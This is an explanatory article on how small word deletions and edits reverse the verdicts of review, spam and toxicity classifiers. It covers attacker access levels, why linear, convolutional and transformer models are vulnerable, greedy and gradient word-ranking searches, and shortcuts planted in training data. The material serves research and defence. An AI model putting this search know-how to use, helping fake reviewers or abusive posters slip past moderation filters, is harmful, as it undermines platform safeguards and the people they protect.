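# How small word edits mislead review filters and content moderation classifiers, and how to defend against them

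## What review and moderation classifiers do, and who would want to mislead them

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Online shops and review sites use classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and to catch fakes. Social platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. Because users write far more than any staff could read, the classifier's output often determines whether a text appears and whether a moderator sees it.

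Changing a few words can sometimes reverse a classifier's verdict on a text that people would still judge the same way. A *lexical edit* changes a text's words or spelling by deleting, inserting, replacing or misspelling words. *Word deletion* removes some words and leaves the rest unchanged. An *adversarial example* is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines the term more loosely, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. With text, most of the difficulty comes from the condition that the correct label stays the same.

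### From a review to a decision

Suppose a customer writes, "Battery died after two days, terrible value." Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and, in newer systems, fragments of rare words. It then converts each token into a number or a list of numbers. The model combines these into a score, say 0.93 for "negative". With a decision threshold of 0.5, the shop files the review as negative. The score is on the correct side of the threshold by 0.43, a distance called the *margin*. An attacker has to move the score across that distance to change the decision.

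Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built a simple film-review classifier in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Its dictionary gave each of 10,000 frequent words its own integer and all other words one shared entry, so misspelling a word had much the same effect as deleting it. A table converted each integer into 128 numbers, called the word's *embedding*. A recurrent network then processed the embeddings in order, carrying information from each word to the next. The model averaged the results over the whole review and converted the average into probabilities for positive and negative. It labelled 78.21% of the test reviews correctly.

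Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested an email spam filter on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. When they counted a wrongly blocked message as ten times as bad as a missed spam, the filter let 94 spam messages through. At a thousand times as bad, it let 165 through. So when a platform sets its threshold to avoid blocking honest users, attackers don't have to lower a message's spam score as far to get it through.

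Several families of model do the scoring. The oldest are linear word-count models, which give every word a fixed weight and add the weights up. In a naive Bayes spam filter the weight is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

so a word that occurs in 2% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail contributes log 4, or about 1.4, towards "spam". Such a filter ignores the order of the words, as Wittel and Wu explain in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*.

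Convolutional networks apply small pattern detectors to runs of neighbouring words, so they can treat "not good" as a unit. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked a typical convolutional network using film reviews and 3,775 reviews of products such as music players. The network had a single convolutional layer on top of 300-number embeddings.

Pretrained transformers such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. Developers then train them further on labelled examples of the specific task. A transformer represents each word as a set of numbers that depend on all the words around it.

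Large language models can classify text from a written instruction that describes the categories, often without any labelled examples. But they sometimes refuse to answer, and *PivotAttack* (2026), which tests attacks on review classifiers, leaves out the texts that its language models refused to classify.

### Three jobs, and who wants them to fail

Sentiment classifiers predict whether a text is favourable, fake-review and spam filters predict whether it comes from an honest source, and abuse classifiers predict whether it breaks rules on matters such as threats or harassment. The models can be identical, but the correct label depends on the opinion expressed in the first case, the source in the second and the rules in the third, so an edit can have different effects in each.

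A review's sentiment depends on its wording, so deleting one "not" can change it. Whether a review is fake depends on who wrote it and why. A paid review stays fake however much its author rewrites it, so the author only has to keep it persuasive. Whether a post is abusive depends partly on its wording and partly on who wrote it and why. If a poster deletes the insult and nothing hurtful remains, the filter is right to pass the post.

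Sellers pay fake reviewers to praise a product, and rivals pay them to criticize it. Like people who post abuse, these reviewers write their own text and can revise it as often as they like. Both groups want a *false negative*, a bad text that the filter lets through. In Dalvi and colleagues' formal model, the adversary may change only its own malicious items, every change has a cost, and the adversary stops once the cost exceeds the gain. A spammer, for example, would not make edits that stop an advertisement from selling.

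A seller with many negative reviews would benefit if a sentiment classifier labeled them positive, but customers wrote those reviews, and the seller usually cannot edit them. The seller does control the product description, replies to reviews, and any reviews the seller pays for, though a seller who pays for reviews is acting as a fake reviewer.

Sentiment classifiers, a very common target in the research, are therefore the ones that the fewest people have reason to mislead. People who write an honest complaint generally want it to register as a complaint, though a customer who suspects that a site buries its bad reviews might not. Researchers probably favour film and product reviews because large labelled collections are public and any reader can check the labels. The results show how classifiers respond to edited text, but they are weaker evidence of what people on review sites actually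 attempt.

Some people want the opposite error, a *false positive*, in which a filter blocks somebody else's legitimate text. They cannot edit that text, so they have to corrupt the examples the filter learns from, which researchers call *poisoning*. Getting past a finished filter is called *evasion*, and it is the main use of word edits to one's own posts. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

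### The spam filters of the early 2000s

Evasion by word choice began with email. Statistical filters learned which words indicated spam, and spammers responded by misspelling those words or padding their messages with innocent ones. People disagreed about whether the padding worked. Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays helped popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not guess the most innocent words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, because they differ for each person.

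Early tests partly supported his view. Graham-Cumming reported in 2004 that adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, with a hidden image in each to reveal which ones arrived, and used the results to identify a small set of words that did get a message through. In the same year, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of one short spam message by adding 100 words to each from a list of common English words. The filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the variants as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, passed none. Graham-Cumming notes a criticism of this test: the messages carried very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

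Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest mathematically as a game between a classifier and an adversary who knows everything about it. In their simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, which raised the number of missed spam messages from 94 to all 481. They then built a filter that estimates how likely it is that an optimal spammer produced each incoming message by disguising another one. It missed 93 spam messages, which is an impressive recovery, but it faced exactly the attack its designers had assumed.

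### What the attacker can see

Real spammers seldom know a filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that they do, and studied an attacker who can only send messages to a test account and see which are blocked. They proved that if the filter is linear with yes-or-no word features, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always disguise a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of trial messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features.

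They also tried the attack on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, a linear model that learns its weights in a different way. The attack took a median of 261,000 *queries* against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, where a query is one submission of a text to see the classifier's output. These medians exclude the runs in which the attack never got started, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

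A companion study by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measures how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries it takes to find those words. The table gives both numbers.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback from the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
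| Queries until enough helpful words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Queries to find the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages on ordinary mail at the same rate of false alarms, but it was much easier to beat when attackers could query the filters. Accuracy on unedited text is a poor guide to resistance to edited text. The remedy that worked was retraining the filters on attacked messages, after which they blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

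Researchers now distinguish four levels of access:

- With *white-box* access the attacker has the model itself, including its internal parameters.
- With the *score visible*, the attacker can submit texts and read off how confident the model is.
- With *verdict only*, the attacker submits texts and learns just the category.
- With *no queries*, the attacker has to guess, or else edits a text until it fools a substitute model and hopes that the edit transfers to the real one.

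The middle two, and often the last, are called *black-box*. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes verdict-only access as the most practical assumption, because most deployed systems return only a verdict. That fits a review site, where reviewers can see whether their review appeared.

Querying a filter also takes resources. Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to deliver, but thought even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. A fake reviewer with a handful of accounts can't send nearly that many queries, but may not need to. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who edited film reviews by hand fooled the classifier in about half of cases, after 10.9 queries on average, while some automated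 attacks needed thousands.

### Neural classifiers and the question of the label

Around 2016, researchers applied the same ideas to neural networks. Papernot and colleagues chose replacement words using the internal gradients of their film-review classifier, which indicate how the output responds to small changes in each input. Changing an average of 9.18 words, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, made the classifier misjudge every review. The result is limited because the reviews were the classifier's own training examples, and because the algorithm could insert any word in the dictionary, even if the sentence no longer made sense or expressed the same opinion.

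Attacks that delete words appeared at about the same time, partly from research on explaining models' decisions. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) explains a decision by searching for the fewest words whose removal changes it. Liang and colleagues used removal as an attack, alongside insertion and modification, and often found it too weak by itself. Removing one adjective from a description of a television series cut the classifier's confidence in the correct category from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the classification. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that makes small spelling changes to the most influential words without using the model's internals. The attack reduced the accuracy of one word-based network by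 68% on average.

How much of this counts as a fault in the classifier depends on *label preservation*, meaning that people would still give the edited text the same label as the original. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) point out in *HotFlip* that a working classifier should change its verdict if someone changes "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie". They allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two such replacements per sentence, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had got right. This figure is not directly comparable with the 100% from Papernot and colleagues, who used different models and texts, but much of the gap must come from which edits each team allowed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had crowdworkers check the output of a range of attacks and found that most of the attacks fooled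 the classifier but often failed to preserve the label.

### Measures of success

Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 untouched reviews correctly. Its *clean accuracy* is 92%. An attacker edits the 920 and reverses the verdict on 460. *Accuracy under attack* is then 46%, and the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, is 50%. When attackers leave alone the texts that the classifier already gets wrong, as here,

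accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The *share of words changed* measures how heavily a text was edited. Changing 3 words in a 60-word review gives a share of 5%. The success rate should be read together with this share, since almost any attack succeeds if it may rewrite enough. Against one of its target models, the method in *PivotAttack* succeeded on 12.9% of Yelp business reviews while changing 1.6% of the tokens, and on 51.5% of the film reviews in a standard collection while changing 6.0%.

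None of these numbers measures whether the edits preserved the correct labels. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that includes sentiment and text-message spam, therefore reports both a raw success rate and a label-consistent one, which excludes edits that changed the correct answer. It also measures how often the model's decision changes when an identical request is repeated, a check that older classifiers hardly needed. The tested model's decisions sometimes did change, so some apparent successes would have happened without any edit. The rate of these changes was lower than the raw success rate of the combined attacks in every group of texts.

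## Why removing a few words can reverse a decision

Deleting words reverses a classifier's decision when those words contributed at least as much to the score as the margin, which is the distance between the score and the decision threshold. The number of words needed depends on how the classifier combines them. For the simplest classifiers, a short calculation gives the exact number.

### Linear models

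A linear model multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs and adds up the results. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero gives a probability of 50%. A word's *contribution* is how much the score for the predicted class falls when the word is removed.

Suppose only four words in a restaurant review affect its score: "excellent" (+1.6), "friendly" (+0.9), "slow" (−0.8) and "bland" (−1.1). The total is +0.6, a margin of 0.6 above the threshold of zero, which gives a 65% probability of "positive". Deleting "friendly" lowers the total to −0.3 and the probability to 43%, so the model classifies the review as negative. Deleting "excellent" instead lowers them to −1.0 and 27%. Deleting "slow" or "bland" raises the total, so the review stays positive.

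The minimum number of deletions needed to reverse a verdict is the smallest K for which the K largest contributions add up to at least the margin. (If they equal it exactly, the score lands on the threshold and the outcome depends on how the software treats ties.) Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, use the same fact to describe a worst-case opponent, whose most harmful K deletions are the K features that contribute most to the margin. No other set of K deletions does more harm, because in a linear model a word's contribution doesn't depend on which other words have been deleted. Their opponent deletes every occurrence of a word, whereas someone who deletes one "excellent" out of three removes only a third of its contribution.

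Now suppose another model reaches +0.6 on a review through twelve words worth 0.05 each. The margin and the 65% probability are the same as before, but an attacker has to remove twelve words instead of one to bring the score down to the threshold, because the weight is less concentrated.

Ordinary training tends to concentrate a classifier's weight on a few features. Most methods penalise large weights to keep the model from fitting accidents of the training data. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, point out that the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights still allows a large weight on one feature if a small weight on another makes up for it. If one feature always equalled the label, a method with this penalty would probably put most of its weight there. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights goes further and favours models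 that use few features. Such models are often wanted because they are compact, but they are more vulnerable to deletion. Dekel and Shamir prefer dense models, which spread the weight over many features.

A classifier that relies heavily on a few words can fail even without an attacker. Globerson and Roweis give the example of "hurricane", a word that might reliably mark spam in the training data and then disappear from later spam. They also built an artificial task with 20 features, one far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from a growing share of the test cases, the error rate of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, rose steadily.

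### Convolutional networks and max-pooling

In a convolutional network, a word's contribution depends on what else is in the text. Each of the network's pattern detectors, called filters, scores every run of two, three or four neighbouring words. In the design that *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) describes, the network then keeps only the highest score that each filter produced anywhere in the text. This step is *max-pooling*. If F(i, j) is the score of filter j on the i-th run of words, the feature that survives is

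p(j) = max(0, largest F(i, j) over all positions i),

and a final linear layer adds up these features with a weight for each. (The zero comes from a common extra step that discards negative values.)

Suppose a filter that responds to praise scores 2.4 on one phrase in a review and 0.3 on the next-best phrase. Deleting the key word from the first phrase can drop the feature from 2.4 to 0.3. If the final layer gives that feature a weight of 1, the total falls by 2.1, more than three times the margin in the restaurant example. If the second-best phrase had scored 2.2, the same deletion would have lowered the total by only 0.2. The size of the drop therefore depends on the gap between the best match and the second best. A network that averaged the scores of 60 phrases would lose only about 0.04 from the feature if one such match disappeared.

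*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) explains that a run of words that no filter selects does not influence the decision. A network with ten filters therefore bases its decision on at most ten short phrases, however long the review is. Some of these phrases are selected only because each filter has to select something. Jacovi and colleagues worked out a cutoff for each filter in a film-review network and set every selected value below its filter's cutoff to zero. This discarded about 44% of the values, and accuracy went up slightly.

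Their analysis of single filters shows how much one word can change a phrase's score. A filter scores a phrase by adding one number for each word position. In a network for electronics reviews, one filter gave "is surprisingly good" 2.3 + 4.32 + 2.8 = 9.42. It gave "is not good" only 1.7, because "not" in the middle position scored −3.4. Deleting "not" removes that negative number, so the network may treat the phrase as praise, as a human reader would.

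Deleting a word also puts words side by side that used to be apart. The filters learned from phrases in real reviews, and Jacovi and colleagues found that they can give high scores to words in positions where those words almost never matter, because training never corrected those scores. Some of a deletion's effect may therefore come from the odd new phrase it creates.

To keep more backup evidence, a network could retain each filter's k strongest matches, as *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) proposes. This also preserves some information about how often a pattern occurs. But in the comparisons in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), keeping only the strongest match consistently gave the best accuracy on ordinary sentences, ahead of keeping the top 5, 10, 15 or 20. Averaging did much worse. Designers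 who choose by accuracy on unaltered text therefore end up with the version that discards all but the strongest match. In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) delete words to attack a review classifier that has this kind of max-pooling layer.

Different filters can still respond to different phrases that support the same decision, so some evidence remains if one phrase is deleted. In one complaint that Jacovi and colleagues analysed, three phrases passed their filters' cutoffs: one around "sucked", one saying that the lights "didn't work" and one calling the item "a bad product".

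### Erasing words until the verdict changes

Sorting and adding no longer gives the exact answer once words interact, so researchers have to search. Li and colleagues state the problem formally. For a text e, find the smallest set of words D such that

label(e without D) ≠ label(e).

Checking every combination of words is impractical for all but short texts. A 120-word review contains about 190 million different sets of five words. Li and colleagues trained a second network to choose which words to remove, and rewarded it more for removing fewer.

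They used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews in which guests had rated aspects such as service, rooms, location and value from one to five. For each aspect, they picked the 50,000 reviews whose rating for it differed most from the ratings for the others, so that a classifier could not simply infer the rating from the review's overall tone. In their printed examples, the erased words tend to be opinions about the aspect being rated. One of their two classifiers needed more erasures than the other and sometimes changed its decision only after passages about other aspects were also erased.

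This evidence is limited in three ways. Li and colleagues give examples but no average number of erased words. Because there are five possible ratings, a change from four to three counts as a changed verdict, which is much easier to cause than turning praise into a complaint. The classifiers also got only 30% to 54% of ratings right, depending on the aspect.

In a more informative test, they erased one word at a time from short film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it carries forward) and a two-way LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions.

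| | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Two-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.3% | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| Effect of erasing "greatest" | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Effect of erasing "wonderful" | 0.7 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Effect of erasing "worst" | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

For nine of the ten sentiment words that Li and colleagues list, the most accurate network was also the most sensitive to losing the word. A model that has learned which words express an opinion should react when they disappear, so sensitivity to deletion is not a defect in itself.

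Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a sentence that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Another was "skip", in advice to skip work and see the film. The network had given both words their usual unfavorable tone, although the sentences were favorable.

### Deleting words while the verdict holds

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) reversed the procedure by repeatedly removing the *least* important word for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One would expect the essential words to remain.

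The remaining words were mostly nonsense. Feng and colleagues cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to the word "did", and a model that answered questions about a paragraph of text still gave the right answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks (answering questions about paragraphs, answering questions about pictures, and judging whether one sentence follows from another), the reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened paragraph questions, against 81 on the full ones. When asked to choose between these fragments and words left over from random deletion, they showed little preference on most of the tasks.

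Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training makes a model confident on normal text but includes no fragments on which it should be unsure. Training for too long does not seem to be the cause, since the researchers found that versions saved earlier in training behaved much the same way.

They report similar results for film-review sentiment, without giving figures. The finding is less strange there, because a review cut down to "dreadful" still justifies a negative verdict, whereas nobody can answer a question cut down to "did". But it shows that a classifier can reach a confidence of 0.9 from very little text, so high confidence is no sign that a verdict has broad support in the text.

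Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of words by importance is unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed a single word ranked as unimportant. This cannot happen in a linear model. Contributions measured on the full text may therefore no longer hold after the first deletion, which is a difficulty for the search algorithms that attackers use.

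Erasure and reduction measure different properties. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) call a word *necessary* to the extent that changing it changes the verdict, and *sufficient* to the extent that keeping it preserves the verdict when other words change. In a review that calls a meal superb, flawless and delicious, each of the three words may be sufficient and none of them necessary. To reverse a verdict by deletion, an attacker needs a small group of words that are jointly necessary, meaning that removing them all changes the verdict.

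Balkır and colleagues avoid simply deleting words in their own measurements because a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A changed verdict might then be due to the unusual text rather than the loss of a particular word. They instead use a language model to replace the removed words with plausible neutral wording. Every experiment that only deletes words leaves the same uncertainty about the cause, though the cause doesn't matter to an attacker.

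### What transformers add

Because a transformer uses context, it can in principle classify "skip work to see it" as a recommendation. But this also means that deleting one word changes the representation of every remaining word. The model can still recover the reviewer's opinion if the rest of the review makes it plain. However, if the deleted word determined how to interpret the others, the deletion removes more than that word's own meaning.

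Redundancy seems to help a good deal when the deletions are untargeted. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns or all verbs, from the inputs of eight large language models and several smaller transformers trained for specific tasks. The systems kept most of their performance on a standard set of film-review sentences.

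Their more detailed results concern a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measure the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (score before − chance).

A model whose accuracy falls from 89% to 70%, where chance is 33%, keeps about 66% of its margin over chance. With all nouns removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their margin on MNLI, a widely used dataset, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose sentences were written to fool models.

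Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trace the difference to cues that remain after the removal. In MNLI, for example, a negation word in the second sentence often goes with the label "contradiction", so a model can use it to predict the label without understanding the pair. To rule out that the models had memorized the test items, the researchers assembled 368 new ones, some in MNLI's style and some written to avoid the best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When the researchers removed the function words that carry the cues, the models kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others.

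So a model can do well without any nouns and still depend on a handful of small words. Removing a whole word class ignores which words a particular verdict depends on, so good results on that test are weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who picks words one by one. A bigger model was not much steadier. The open model OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI without nouns at 7 billion parameters and 70% at 32 billion. Grok 4.7, the only system tested that reasons before it answers, did not show the large gap between the collections, but this result is based on 400 items per task.

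Deleting words also made the language models favour one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this shift. Some decisions therefore change because the text has become strange and the model falls back on a default answer, even though enough information remains to get the answer right.

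### Lost evidence and irrelevant words

Deleting a word can reverse a classifier's decision for two reasons. The word may have been real evidence, like "not" in "not good" or "friendly" in the restaurant review. Or it may have been what researchers call a *shortcut*, a word such as an actor's name that tends to appear with one label in the training data but should not affect the decision.

When the removed words were real evidence for the label, whether the decision should change depends on how much evidence remains. If "not good" was the only opinion in a review, removing it changes the review's meaning, and the classifier is right to change its decision. If the review also says that the food was cold and the waiter rude, people will still read it as a complaint, and a classifier that no longer labels it as one has put too much weight on two words. Only people's judgements of the edited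 text can distinguish these cases. Pure shortcuts are simpler to assess because the correct label is the same with or without the word.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted shortcuts in training data to see how few examples a model needs to learn them. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify short excerpts from film reviews. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of one of two actors, a "good" one who appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" one who appeared only in negative reviews. They then tested the model on the same reviews with different names in them.

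| Name in the review | Positive reviews classified correctly | Negative reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" actor | 96.8% | 33.4% |
| Original name | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| "Bad" actor | 54.3% | 87.4% |

Misleading names lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even an imperfect association lowered accuracy: the drop was still 4 points when names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and the name contradicted the label in one in five of those.

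The top row matters most for word deletion. Positive reviews with the "good" actor's name came out right 97% of the time, and the same reviews with their original names 84% of the time. So for about 13 in 100 of them the correct verdict depended on the name, and taking it out would probably reverse that verdict while changing nothing about the opinion. (Eshuijs and colleagues swapped names and did not delete them.)

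They also traced the effect inside the network. A few attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, responded strongly to the name and pushed the output towards a label before the model had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads is one possible defence.

Experiments with planted names show that classifiers can rely on shortcuts, but not how often real classifiers do. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. A language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests kept those that correlated with a label in the training data. Another language model then rewrote texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had relied on the pattern.

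Ravuru and Srivastava did not find this effect for sentiment. They could test five word patterns on one film-review collection and eight on another, and replacing them with other words of the same meaning changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. They expected this, since sentiment words correlate with the label because they express it. The result is encouraging but narrow. It comes from a single training run of one model, and it doesn't show that BERT would keep its verdict if the words were deleted without replacement.

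For toxicity, by contrast, all ten patterns they found in a large collection of online comments influenced both BERT and its relative RoBERTa. Six contained terms for demographic groups, and others included interjections and frequent use of "you". One was derogatory language, which seems relevant to whether a comment is toxic, so the list mixes shortcuts with evidence. The patterns often occur together and the rewriting removed them together, so the effect of each one alone may be smaller than measured. BERT classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall, but only 59.0% in the worst combination of demographic group and label. RoBERTa, generally the stronger model, scored 55.7% there.

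*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes how classifiers come to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity and then flag neutral or anti-racist posts. This likely happens because hateful comments often mention the groups they attack. If the author of a wrongly flagged post deletes the group's name and the flag disappears, the edit has corrected a mistake rather than caused one, so it is not an adversarial example.

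In a hateful post, the same word can be real evidence. Balkır and colleagues use the example "I hate women". The word "women" should not be sufficient for a verdict of hate speech, since merely mentioning women is harmless, but it should be largely necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. They found that a classifier tends to flag harmless statements about a group when the group's name is too close to being sufficient for its verdict. If the name is not necessary enough, the classifier tends to flag abuse of things that no hate-speech rule protects, such as cauliflower. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) also finds that how easily edited text misleads a toxicity classifier varies substantially with the group the text is about.

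## How the decisive words are found

To reverse a classifier's verdict by deleting words, an attacker needs the smallest set of words whose removal changes the verdict but not the label people would give the text. A program can query the classifier but can't check how people would label the text, so search algorithms rely on rules instead, such as a minimum similarity between the old and new text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares algorithms on this basis and assumes that every text that passes the rules keeps its original label.

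Trying every set of words is impractical, since a 200-word review contains about 1.3 million sets of three words. Replacing words makes the search even larger. If each of W words has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, or about 7 × 10^20 for 20 words with ten substitutes each. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

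Attackers use *greedy search* to find the decisive words. They delete the word whose removal lowers the classifier's score most, test all the remaining words again, and repeat until its decision changes. Three deletions from a 200-word review take 200 + 199 + 198 = 597 queries. A version with fewer queries ranks the words once and deletes them in that order, which takes 200 queries for the ranking and one more after each deletion.

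Both versions find the smallest set in a linear model, where words' contributions don't interact. In a neural network, deleting one word can make the ranking out of date, as Feng and colleagues found. Greedy search can also miss words that matter only together, such as "superb", "flawless" and "delicious" in the meal example. Removing any one of them may barely change the score, so none ranks high. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several promising versions of the text at each step instead of one.

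Li and colleagues trained a network to choose which words to delete, rather than ranking them. The network received a reward of 1/2 for changing the verdict with two deletions and 1/10 for doing so with ten. Another training term encouraged it to keep or remove neighbouring words together.

### Ranking the words

The most direct way to rank words is *leave-one-out*, which deletes each word in turn, records its contribution to the verdict, and puts it back. This takes one query per word. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, rank a word higher if deleting it alone changes the verdict. They score such a word by adding the old class's original probability to the new class's probability after the deletion.

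*Masking* also takes one query per word, but it replaces the word with a placeholder, so the other words keep their positions. Liang and colleagues used blank spaces of the same length as the word, because one of their networks processed individual characters and was sensitive to the layout of the text. Masking and deletion can give different results. In the television description mentioned earlier, blanking out the adjective lowered confidence by 26.9 percentage points, while deleting it lowered confidence by 35.0 points.

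With white-box access, an attacker can estimate every word's influence at once from the gradient. This takes one forward pass, which computes the classifier's output, and one backward pass, which computes how the error would respond to small changes in each input. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the effect of swapping item a for item b as

(gradient for b) − (gradient for a).

One pair of passes covers every possible swap in the text. Testing the swaps one by one would take thousands of queries even for a short text.

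However, a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and removing a word is a large one. Gao and colleagues compared ways of ranking words in their misspelling attack, DeepWordBug, which they allowed up to 30 character edits per text. On Yelp reviews, a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.4% when words were chosen at random, to 88.4% with gradient ranking, and to 37.8% with masking. It fell slightly further, to 34.5%, with a ranking designed for networks that process words in order. This ranking compares the score for the text from a given word to the end with the score for the text from the next word to the end. Against a convolutional network that processed characters, it did much worse than masking.

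Yoo and colleagues found much smaller differences between gradients and leave-one-out in most of their tests. One likely reason is that their attacks could continue down the whole list, so they could still reach a badly ranked word. Liang and colleagues also found that gradients and masking ranked mostly the same words as important across a collection of product reviews, with seven of the top ten words shared for positive reviews and eight for negative ones.

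Lei and colleagues combined the approaches by using gradients to shortlist five words and then testing combinations of replacements for them. Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, this succeeded on 55.9% of texts, compared with 45.0% for greedy search on scores alone and 9.1% for gradients alone. It also took about a quarter as long as the score-based search. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the network randomly switched off 5% of its units while classifying. The score-based search changes one word at a time, and that noise can hide the effect of a single change.

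### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Lei and colleagues also showed that greedy search is guaranteed to do fairly well against certain networks. They study an attacker who may make at most m edits and wants the highest possible score for the wrong class. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, a property called *submodularity*: an edit may never add more to the score after other edits than it would have added before them. If f(S) is the score after the edits in S, and T contains all of S and possibly more, then for any further edit x

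f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T).

Under this condition, some edit always closes at least 1/m of the gap between the current score and the best score that m edits can reach. Greedy search picks an edit at least that good, so after m steps at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase.

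The score increase guaranteed by greedy search may not be enough to change the verdict. If the best edits would raise the score by 3.0, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by at least about 1.9. If changing the verdict takes an increase of 2.5, the best edits would succeed but the greedy ones might not. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many more edits greedy search may need than the smallest set that works.

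The conditions on the network are strict. Lei and colleagues' proof for convolutional networks assumes that:

- the runs of words that the filters score do not overlap;
- the weights in the final layer are never negative;
- every permitted replacement raises each filter's response or leaves it unchanged;
- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no final step that converts scores to probabilities.

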